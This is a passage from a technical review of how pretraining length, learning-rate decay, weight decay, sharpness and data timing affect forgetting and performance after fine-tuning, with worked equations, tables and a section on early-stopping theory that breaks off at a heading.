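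| 32 billion | 3.55 | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| 64 billion | 3.48 | 3.52 | 3.64 |
| 128 billion | 3.44 | 3.51 | 3.72 |

In the last column, the loss falls and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve. The inflection point is the token budget at which performance starts to get worse, here 64 billion. With the smaller change, the loss is still falling at 128 billion tokens. In the real experiments, too, the inflection point came earlier with more noise. A developer who sees no decline can therefore conclude only that, for that amount of change, the inflection point is beyond the token budgets tested, if it exists.

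### Fixed and tuned learning rates

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including maths problems, code and sentiment classification. The results were similar to those from adding noise, although fine-tuning might be expected to do less damage because it changes weights in a particular direction. At a fixed learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long the pretraining had been, so a fixed rate is roughly comparable to a fixed amount of noise. Perplexity on web text rose more after longer pretraining, and inflection points came earlier at higher learning rates. At high enough rates, even perplexity on the fine-tuning task eventually got worse as pretraining got longer.

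In practice, developers tune the learning rate, and a model with longer pretraining may do best with a lower one. The researchers therefore chose the rate that gave each model its best result on the fine-tuning task. Even then, longer pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six datasets they discuss in most detail, and perplexity on the task itself for two. One dataset, of questions about social situations, showed neither problem.

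One explanation for the differences is how fast the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the gentler fine-tuning makes up for the model's extra sensitivity. If it falls slowly, the model may keep getting better at the new task while losing more of what it knew. If it stays the same, the model gets worse at the new task and also loses more of its earlier abilities. A developer can protect those abilities by choosing a rate below the best one, but then the model learns less of the new task. This also means that testing several checkpoints at one learning rate, which saves compute, is unfair to the later ones.

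### A linear model of forgetting

Springer and colleagues also proved that the effect must occur in a very simple network that multiplies its input by two matrices, $W_1W_2$. Pretraining fits this product to a target matrix, which splits into $d$ independent features with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$. If the weights start close to zero, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first, and learning feature $n$ lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma_n^2$.

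Suppose someone then adds noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. Learning feature $n$ before that changes the expected loss after the noise by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra loss from noise. Learning a feature requires larger weights in both matrices, and each matrix multiplies the noise in the other. The second term is the benefit of learning the feature. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the post-noise loss by 3, and learning one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. The model learns weak features last, so if the weakest are below $2d\gamma^2$, enough pretraining passes the inflection point.

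For fine-tuning, the model assumes a new target with the same features at different strengths. Features that the network has already learned move towards their new strengths independently of one another, while a feature that is still at zero stays there. Regularisation adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the pretrained solution. A feature with old strength $\sigma$ and new strength $s$ then ends at

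$$\frac{s + \lambda\sigma}{1+\lambda}$$

For a feature with $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 3$, the errors below are the squared distances from its final strength to the two targets.

| Case | Final strength | Error on the pretraining task | Error on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining stopped before learning it | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Learned, no penalty | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Learned, $\lambda = 3$ | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

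Without a penalty, if $s$ is more than $2\sigma$, the network ends up worse at the pretraining task than if it had never learned the feature. The penalty raises this threshold to $(2+\lambda)\sigma$, so the inflection point comes later, but the network no longer fits the new task properly.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The network is linear, the new task uses exactly the same features as pretraining, and it depends on the weakest of them much more than pretraining did. Nobody knows whether instruction tuning resembles this. In the linear model, learning the weakest feature always reduces error on the new task, so the model offers a reason for the lower ARC scores after SFT but not for the lower AlpacaEval scores in the table.

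### Sharpness

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when a model's weights change slightly. Near the end of pretraining the loss has almost no slope, so for a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta$,

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers usually summarise them in one of two ways. The largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace gives the sum over all directions.

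The trace determines the average damage from random noise. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ on every weight, the expected rise in loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. A two-weight model with eigenvalues of 10 and 0 therefore has the same expected rise as one with eigenvalues of 5 and 5. But the first model's largest eigenvalue is twice as high, so the most harmful change of a given size does twice as much damage.

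Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, so the curvature in that direction is what matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature in 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code and found that it grew steadily with more pretraining. This group shares several members with Springer's.

Curvature still doesn't predict the amount of forgetting accurately. In the checkpoints Springer and colleagues examined, the formula worked for small changes, but large changes did much more damage than it predicted. Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the damage. Both results suggest that fine-tuning can move a model beyond the region where the formula holds.

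### Is learning-rate decay to blame?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that models become sharper because the learning rate decays late in pretraining, not simply because they have been trained on more tokens.

They first fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates, testing them on six general benchmarks during training. At the same SFT training loss, the models trained with higher learning rates had forgotten more. So two models can imitate their training examples equally well and still differ in how much general ability they have left.

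To find out why, they measured drift, the angle between the base model's internal representations and the fine-tuned model's. Within a single update, drift grew in proportion to the length of the step, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly. For illustration, suppose that a step of length $a$ causes $a$ units of drift and lowers the loss by $a - a^2/2$. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, so it causes about 1.1 units of drift for each unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so it causes 2. Starting from a later, sharper pretraining checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

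Gradient descent theory links learning-rate decay to sharpness. If the curvature in some direction is $h$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance to the lowest point in that direction by $1 - \eta h$. Once $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights leave the steep region. This limits how sharp a solution training can settle in. In simple networks, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to climb to about $2/\eta$ and stay there. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so training can settle in sharper solutions. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

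Rofin and colleagues then tracked sharpness during the pretraining of five language models. Calculating eigenvalues for models of that size would take too much compute, so they added slight noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In a model with 14 million parameters, this estimate closely followed the largest eigenvalue.

Two of the five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a decay at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone caused the increase, forgetting should have grown steadily throughout.

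But the timing alone doesn't prove that decay is the cause. Developers often bring in different data late in pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did in mid-training, and that change could coincide with the decay. The researchers tried to test the cause directly by restarting SmolLM3 from a checkpoint in the constant phase and training it for 2,000 more steps, once at a constant rate and once with a decay to zero over the last 1,000. Sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly, whereas it should have risen only in the second run if decay were the cause.

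They suggest that 2,000 steps were too few, or that their substitute training data disturbed the result. Either is plausible, since the run covered only about 4 billion tokens. Still, their most direct test of the cause failed, and they say they can't claim causality.

Smaller models provide better causal evidence. Watts and colleagues varied the length of the learning-rate decay in 60-million-parameter models and found that a shorter decay led to less forgetting. However, all of Springer's small models finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. This result isn't decisive, because a longer run on the same kind of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates.

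A stronger objection comes from training without learning-rate decay. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on a steady mixture of eight languages, keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Every 5 billion tokens, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the mixture, and recorded how quickly its validation loss fell. All three models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. This experiment measured learning speed, not forgetting, so decay could still account for most of the forgetting. But avoiding decay would probably not make unlimited pretraining harmless.

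### Replications and larger models

A separate group, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), repeated the main result on the same family of checkpoints. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, they found that ordinary SFT of OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU gave worse results after longer pretraining.

They then tried a gentler transition, starting fine-tuning on a weighted average of the pretraining and SFT losses and gradually moving all the weight to the SFT loss. For comparison, they also mixed a constant share of pretraining text into the data throughout SFT. With either method, the decline shrank or disappeared, and the best TULU result overall came from the checkpoint with the most pretraining.

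The last checkpoint was worse under one way of fine-tuning, not in every respect, so a developer who can mix pretraining text into the fine-tuning data may do best to keep it. This takes some extra compute and access to the pretraining data, which users of most open-weight models don't have. Other researchers change pretraining instead, by leaving out learning-rate decay (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026), using stronger weight decay (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026), or penalising sharpness (Watts and colleagues).

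In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unfinished learning-rate schedules at a more realistic size. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, each with a complete decay, then gave them all the same further pretraining on maths, the same SFT and the same reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit of longer pretraining came before 80 billion tokens. The table compares the two longest runs after SFT. Pass@16 and the majority vote use 16 sampled responses, and the single answer is the model's most likely one.

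| Measure after SFT | 160 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, single answer | 12.8% | 14.1% |
| Maths, pass@16 | 34.5% | 36.0% |
| Other reasoning, single answer | 23.8% | 25.3% |
| Other reasoning, majority vote | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Other reasoning, pass@16 | 55.3% | 54.4% |

Two of the five measures fell, each by less than a percentage point. After reinforcement learning, the same two fell by about two points. These results are better evidence that the benefits of pretraining level off than that longer pretraining does harm. But 320 tokens per parameter is far short of the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B got worse.

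For larger models, the evidence is mostly extrapolation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained models of eight sizes, up to 314 million parameters, on one language after another, and fitted a curve to the point at which each began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The number of tokens before that point grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.83. The curve puts that point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' results, in which the smaller model got worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens and the larger ones had not by 3 trillion.

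The agreement is encouraging but only weak evidence for the curve. A seven-billion-parameter model is 22 times the size of the largest one in the fit, and any prediction above 3 trillion tokens would have matched the result for the larger models. If the curve is right, the onset for Llama-3-8B is at about 10 trillion tokens, well below the 15 trillion it was trained on. A direct test would be to fine-tune checkpoints from before and after that point.

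Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports how much several models with one to eight billion parameters gained from further training on newer text. Models pretrained on more tokens per parameter tended to gain less, with a rank correlation of −0.63, although Llama-3.1-8B gained less than two smaller models with higher ratios. The models were few and came from different developers with different training data, so the correlation could easily have another cause.

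*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related finding from OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on maths problems. Longer pretraining could make the outcome of fine-tuning less stable when the researchers disturbed the weights slightly along the way. A developer comparing late checkpoints may therefore need more repeat runs to tell a real difference from luck.

### Alignment or forgotten capabilities?

Most of this evidence concerns forgetting. Springer's experiments with small models mainly measure perplexity on web text, Watts and colleagues measure pretraining loss and general benchmarks, and Rofin and colleagues deliberately leave out the fine-tuned models' performance on new instructions. Their results show that longer pretraining can leave a model with less of its knowledge and reasoning ability after SFT, but not that it makes the model less able or less likely to follow instructions.

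The AlpacaEval results are the main exception. Springer's group and Patil's group both found that OLMo-1B's responses to instructions got worse with longer pretraining under ordinary SFT. These results measure alignment quality, since a judge compared the models' own responses, but forgetting may explain the decline. A judge will often prefer the response from the model that knows more, so a model that has lost knowledge can lose comparisons even if it follows instructions just as well. Testing both models on instructions that need almost no knowledge, such as formatting requests, would help distinguish lost knowledge from worse instruction following.

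One very small model seemed to lose the ability to learn a new kind of behaviour after longer pretraining. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters, trained during SFT to call software tools. The model scored 0.23 on the tool-use test when it was pretrained on about half the recommended number of tokens. When it was pretrained on about twice the recommended number, it scored close to zero after nearly every version of SFT the developers tried, and 0.16 after the best one. Its scores on two other tests were no worse. The developers suspect that the problem disappears at one billion parameters or more, but they have not tested this.

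None of these experiments covers safety behaviour. Three groups (Springer's, Patil's and Rofin's) trained OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, which includes conversations about harmful requests, but none reported how often the resulting models refused such requests. Watts and colleagues list preference optimisation and reinforcement learning among the later stages that still need testing. A fall in general benchmark scores after SFT is therefore a reason to test an earlier checkpoint or a gentler fine-tuning method, but it is not evidence that the later checkpoint will produce a less safe model.

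## Which pretraining choices lower the loss but leave a model harder to fine-tune?

Decaying the learning rate at the end of pretraining, using a moderate peak learning rate and using little weight decay can each lower held-out loss. In several experiments, models trained with the opposite choice had a higher loss but did better after SFT or forgot less. The models in each comparison were trained on the same amount of text, so this problem is separate from catastrophic overtraining. Most of the differences are small, and no repeated pretraining runs with different random seeds are reported for the larger experiments.

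### Equal loss, different transfer

Earlier researchers had found that models with different architectures could have the same pretraining loss but transfer differently. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that this can also happen with models that share an architecture.

They trained models to fill in masked tokens in artificial text. Because they had built the generators, they could calculate the entropy of the data and tell when a model had almost reached the lowest possible loss. One generator was a random grammar, for which the lowest possible loss was 3.196. The downstream tasks used linear probing to identify hidden grammatical categories.

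| Model | Loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model had the same 235 million parameters as the ordinary one, but an extra training objective made its features less useful while barely changing the loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose features are the true probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but the least useful features of the three, so a model can predict text perfectly without representing the text's structure in a form that a simple classifier can use.

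Liu and colleagues attributed better transfer to flatness, the opposite of sharpness. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the adversarial one. Larger models and models trained for longer after the loss had levelled off were also flatter and transferred better.

They also proved that training can favour flat solutions. Even at the lowest possible loss, individual tokens remain unpredictable, so each batch still pushes the weights in a random direction. These pushes are larger where the loss is steeper. If many settings of the weights $\theta$ share the lowest loss, the pushes make the weights drift among them towards flatter ones:

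$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H(\theta))$$

Here $\nabla_{\Gamma}$ is the gradient along the set of lowest-loss solutions, and one unit of time $t$ is $1/\eta^2$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes the same drift take 100 times as many steps. The proof covers only plain gradient descent with very small learning rates, but it suggests one way learning-rate decay could leave a model sharper.

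Real pretraining stops well before the lowest possible loss. Watts and colleagues studied that earlier stage and found the reverse, with sharpness growing as pretraining continued. Both results can be right, because Liu and colleagues' models had stopped improving and Watts and colleagues' models had not.

### Learning-rate decay

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues tested learning rate decay at a more realistic scale. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and eight-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. One model of each size kept a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. The other six used one of three decay schedules, which lowered the rate to either zero or a tenth of its peak.

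The researchers then ran SFT on the Tulu 3 instruction mixture. For each model, they tried learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001 and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score. Their SFT average combined AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Without decay, the held-out loss was 0.071 higher than the best decayed model's at one billion parameters and 0.127 higher at eight billion, but the SFT average was 0.3 and 1.1 points better, respectively. The researchers found the same reversal when they added a mid-training stage and when they pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens.

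For the mid-trained models, the average covered four more tests, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the table below, each lead is the constant-rate model's score minus the best score of any decayed model. The leads without GSM8K are recalculated from the paper's scores on each test.

| Model | Extra loss without decay | Lead in SFT average | Lead without GSM8K | Lead on AlpacaEval |
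|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.071 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 8B | 0.127 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1B, mid-trained | 0.062 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8B, mid-trained | 0.102 | 1.1 | −0.5 | −5.6 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, mid-trained | 0.055 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

We can't tell directly whether these leads are larger than seed noise, because the researchers report no repeated runs or error bars. Two of the one-billion-parameter models offer a rough comparison. They followed the same schedule until the final quarter of training, when one model's learning rate decayed to zero and the other's to a tenth of the peak. Their losses differed by only 0.004, but their SFT averages differed by about a point. A lead of 0.3 is well within that range, and a lead of 1.1 is not clearly outside it.

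The constant rate came first in all six comparisons, which is more persuasive than its lead in any one of them. If the schedule made no difference, it would come first in a given comparison only about one time in seven or eight. The comparisons are not independent, because they share fine-tuning data and tests, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

However, much of the lead in the mid-trained models comes from GSM8K. The clearest case is a pair of eight-billion-parameter models that had the same pretraining and differed only in whether the learning rate decayed during mid-training. Before SFT, the model with decay scored 53.9% and the one without scored 52.8%. After SFT, the model with decay scored 34.5% and the one without scored 54.7%. The 20-point gap is unlikely to be seed noise, but it could have a narrow cause, such as a change in how the model formats its answers. The researchers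 also gave the models eight worked examples before SFT and one afterwards.

AlpacaEval, the closest of these tests to measuring alignment quality, shows no consistent benefit from leaving out learning-rate decay. The constant-rate model scored higher in three comparisons, by at most 1.1 points, tied in one, and scored lower in two, once by 5.6 points.

There is better evidence that the decayed models' advantage in loss did not persist through SFT. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation*, a study of 150-million-parameter models, a 0.05 difference in validation loss accompanied a difference of one or two points in average benchmark accuracy.

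Judging by *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an extra loss of 0.071 should be noticeable. Before SFT, the one-billion-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate did score 1.7 points below the best decayed one on general benchmarks, but that deficit disappeared after SFT. A developer who chose the decayed model for its lower loss would have gained little or nothing after fine-tuning, whether or not the constant rate was better.

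### Weight decay

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the weights $\theta$ at each training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0004, this shrinks the weights by 0.004% per step.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of questions with worked reasoning. When they pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, using more weight decay than usual improved both the loss and the fine-tuned model's performance, so the two measures mostly agreed.

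When the researchers pretrained OLMo-2-1B on 140 tokens per parameter, the weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not give the best model after fine-tuning. The loss was 2.6088 at the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. After fine-tuning, the model trained at 0.3 did best and the one trained at 0.1 did worst. Before fine-tuning, the model trained at 1.0 also scored five percentage points lower on general benchmarks, so a developer would have had two reasons to reject it.

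Stronger weight decay leaves a model with smaller weights, so the same fine-tuning learning rate changes them more in proportion to their size. Models with stronger weight decay might have done better partly for this reason. Han and colleagues tried several fine-tuning learning rates on the models with 20 tokens per parameter, and more weight decay still helped. They did not do this for the models with 140 tokens per parameter, where the loss and the fine-tuned results disagreed. The model with the usual weight decay also came from another research project, so it may have differed in other small ways.

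To test for harmful behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 general instructions plus 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then used a reward model to rate the harmfulness of its responses to 100 malicious requests. They report that more weight decay during pretraining helped here too. With so few requests and an automatic rater, this is only early evidence that the effect extends to safety.

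### Peak learning rate and sharpness-aware training

Watts and colleagues measured how much a model forgets while learning a new task to a given level. For each pretrained model, they tried many fine-tuning learning rates and recorded the loss on the new task and on the original web text. Comparing models at the same new-task loss ensures that a model doesn't appear to forget less just because it learned less.

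For models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest held-out loss. But the balance between learning and forgetting during fine-tuning kept improving up to a rate of 0.003, the highest tested. Similarly, decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest decay tested, gave the best balance.

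They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which penalises sharpness directly by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Each step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. The correction is large when the loss is low at the original weights but high a short distance away.

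In the 60-million-parameter models, learning to write code raised the loss on web text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and 0.1 after SAM. Models trained with SAM still forgot less than ordinary models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, which suggests that SAM doesn't help only by slowing training down, in effect stopping it early.

SAM roughly doubles the compute for each step, so they also tried using it only at the end of training. They took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on another 50 billion, with and without SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model's benchmark average was slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2. After SFT on the Tulu 3 instructions, its average had fallen 35% less than the other model's. With two maths datasets, the drop was 31% and 22% smaller. The paper is inconsistent about whether SAM helped with a fourth dataset,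 of music-related text.

These experiments do not test whether the SAM model gives better answers to instructions.

### Showing the model post-training data early

A developer can also make a skill last longer by changing when the model first sees the relevant data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied three stages of training: pretraining on web text, post-training on a smaller dataset, and later fine-tuning on something else. The last stage might be a customer adapting a released model. They measured the loss on the post-training data twice:

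$$L_{\text{immediate}} = L(\theta_{\text{post}};\,D_{\text{post}}), \qquad L_{\text{retained}} = L(\theta_{\text{ft}};\,D_{\text{post}})$$

Both use the same held-out text, but $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is the model just after post-training and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the model after the later fine-tuning.

In one experiment, researchers post-trained 135-million-parameter models on music-related text, then trained them on chemistry text. Some of the models had already seen part of the music data during pretraining. When post-training on music continued until the loss stopped improving, loss on music text was nearly the same right after that stage, regardless of how much music data the models had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry training, loss on music text was lower for models that had seen more music data in pretraining.

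Those models had also seen more music data in total, which could explain the benefit. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music example exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Saving all the music data for post-training gave the lowest immediate loss, but moving some of it into pretraining gave a lower retained loss. A developer choosing by immediate loss would have picked the model whose new skill was most fragile.

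This is stronger evidence against relying on held-out loss than the other cases. Feng and colleagues wanted the model to retain what it had learned from certain data, and even the loss on that same data did not predict what it would retain. They found similar benefits with instruction data and in one-billion-parameter models, but did not test preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or refusals of harmful requests.

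Their explanation uses the same kind of two-matrix linear network as Springer and colleagues' account of forgetting. Some of its features are specialised, meaning that only the post-training data uses them. If pretraining includes no post-training data, the network never learns these features, so post-training has to alter features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning overwrites the changes. If post-training data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining mixture, a specialised feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. For example, a 5% share gives a feature of strength 10 an effective strength of 0.5, which may be enough for the network to learn it. Later fine-tuning then doesn't change the feature, because the new data doesn't use it.

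### Is flatness the cause?

Flatness may make models easier to fine-tune, or it may only tend to accompany the real cause. Yano and colleagues found that decay left models two to three times as sharp, and that sharper models had lower SFT scores, with a correlation of −0.71. But they measured only seven models, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Decay also changes other things about a model, so even with more models the correlation could not show whether flatness is the cause.

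Another difficulty is that two networks can behave identically but differ in sharpness, a point that Watts and colleagues credit to Dinh and colleagues (2017). For example, a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with loss $(ab-1)^2$, has a Hessian trace of $2(a^2+b^2)$ at the lowest loss. The trace is 4 when $a=b=1$ and about 200 when $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, although the two networks' outputs match on every input.

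Whether the extra sharpness matters depends on how fine-tuning changes the weights. Adding 0.1 to $b$ raises the loss to 0.01 in the flatter network and to 1 in the sharper one. Increasing $b$ by 10% raises the loss to 0.01 in both. The usual optimiser, AdamW, takes steps of roughly similar size for large and small weights, so sharpness probably matters in practice. But a developer can't predict how much a model will forget from its sharpness alone.

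The SAM experiments are the strongest evidence for a causal role, because they changed the training to reduce sharpness and compared models with the same loss. The SAM-trained models also had lower curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved them, as the explanation predicts. But SAM may change more than sharpness. Wen and colleagues (2023), cited by Watts and colleagues, found that reducing sharpness is not the only way such algorithms help.

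Flatness is also a better explanation for remembering than for learning, because a flat loss on web text protects what the model already knows but doesn't necessarily help it learn a new task. Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more weight decay learned new tasks better, but they did not measure sharpness. They suggest other reasons, including features that are easier to separate and less overfitting to the pretraining data, but describe their evidence for these as correlational. Early exposure has an explanation that doesn't involve flatness.

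Reducing sharpness therefore probably reduces forgetting, but sharpness is unlikely to be the only reason models with similar losses differ after fine-tuning. Measuring the curvature of the weight-decay models in the direction of fine-tuning would be a useful test. If the models that learned best were no flatter than the others, flatness could not explain their advantage.

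## Why can validation loss rise while the answers improve?

Validation loss can rise while the answers improve because loss depends on how confident a model is, while accuracy depends only on which answer it prefers. A few confident mistakes can raise the average loss a lot, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall. This often happens in SFT, where a model goes through a small set of examples several times and becomes more confident with each pass. A developer who stops training when validation loss starts to rise may stop too soon.

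The usual advice to stop at that point has a sound basis in early-stopping theory, which shows that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is a good choice if the goal is low loss on more data of the same kind. The theory doesn't cover other goals, such as accuracy or human preference.

### Training time as a penalty

Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted its training data as closely as it can. Researchers have used it with neural networks since at least 1989, but the theory is clearest for least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error. Let $X$ hold the inputs for $n$ examples, $y$ the values to predict, and $\beta$ the model's coefficients. Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats the step

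$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \frac{\epsilon}{n}X^{\top}(y - X\beta)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The matrix $X^{\top}X/n$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue $s$ for each one measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. Each step removes a fraction $\epsilon s$ of the remaining distance to the least-squares solution in that direction. After $k$ steps, the model has covered a fraction

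$$1-(1-\epsilon s)^k \approx 1-e^{-ts}, \qquad t = \epsilon k$$

of the distance. It therefore learns quickly in directions where the inputs vary a lot and slowly in the others.

Ridge regression gets a similar result in a different way. It adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ to the average squared error, which keeps the coefficients small, and then solves the problem completely. In each direction, the solution covers a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the distance. When $s$ is small, the fractions for early stopping and ridge regression are about $ts$ and $s/\lambda$. These are equal if

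$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t} = \frac{1}{\epsilon k}$$

so doubling the number of steps has roughly the same effect as halving the penalty.

Early stopping only approximately matches ridge regression. At $t=3$, gradient descent has covered 95% of the distance in a direction with $s=1$ and 26% in one with $s=0.1$, while ridge regression with $\lambda=1/3$ covers 75% and 23%. But *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, with $\lambda=1/t$ and very small steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of the ridge coefficients, however long training lasts. When each method uses its best setting and the errors are averaged over possible true coefficients, the ratio is at most 1.22. In the paper's simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two methods' best results differed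 by 0.4%.

The link between early stopping and weight penalties also holds in other settings. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that, for any learning-rate schedule, stopping early gives the exact solution to a ridge problem whose penalty can differ between directions. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with penalised training for a wide class of losses that includes the cross-entropy of a linear classifier. With the penalty set to $1/t$, the weights from the two methods never point more than 45 degrees apart.

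### Why held-out loss has a minimum

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, explained the best stopping point by comparing two training paths that start together and move apart. The first path, which training would follow with unlimited data, leads to the true relationship between inputs and outputs. The second, which training follows on the actual sample, usually leads to a function that also fits the noise. Bias is the distance left to go on the first path, and variance is the gap between the two paths, so longer training reduces bias but increases variance.

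For least squares, Ali and colleagues' analysis gives both quantities. At the training inputs, the expected squared prediction error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

$$\sum_i \left[s_i b_i^2 e^{-2ts_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-e^{-ts_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $b_i$ is the true coefficient in direction $i$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

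The table below uses made-up values for a model with two directions. The inputs vary a lot in the first direction, which matters a great deal ($s=1$, $b=10$), and little in the second, which matters less ($s=0.1$, $b=2$). The noise term $\sigma^2/n$ is 4.

| Training time $t$ | Matching ridge penalty | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.10 | 3.12 | 5.22 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
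| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.60 | 5.65 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The error is lowest near $t=3$, when the model has learned almost all of the first direction and about a quarter of the second. Learning the rest of the second direction would remove only 0.22 of bias but add 3.73 of variance, because most of the sample's pattern in that direction is noise.

More data leaves less noise to fit, so the best stopping point comes later. Yao and colleagues proved an error bound for training with a constant step size and stopping after about $m^{1/(2r+2)}$ steps, where $m$ is the number of examples and $r$ measures how smooth the true relationship is. If $r=1$, having 16 times as much data doubles this number of steps and halves the error bound.

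In practice, nobody knows $r$. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) gives a rule for choosing the stopping time from the data, but most developers just measure the loss on held-out examples. With enough examples, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss will also have close to the lowest expected loss on new examples from the same source. This guarantee doesn't extend to a different loss or to examples from another source.

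### Loss and accuracy

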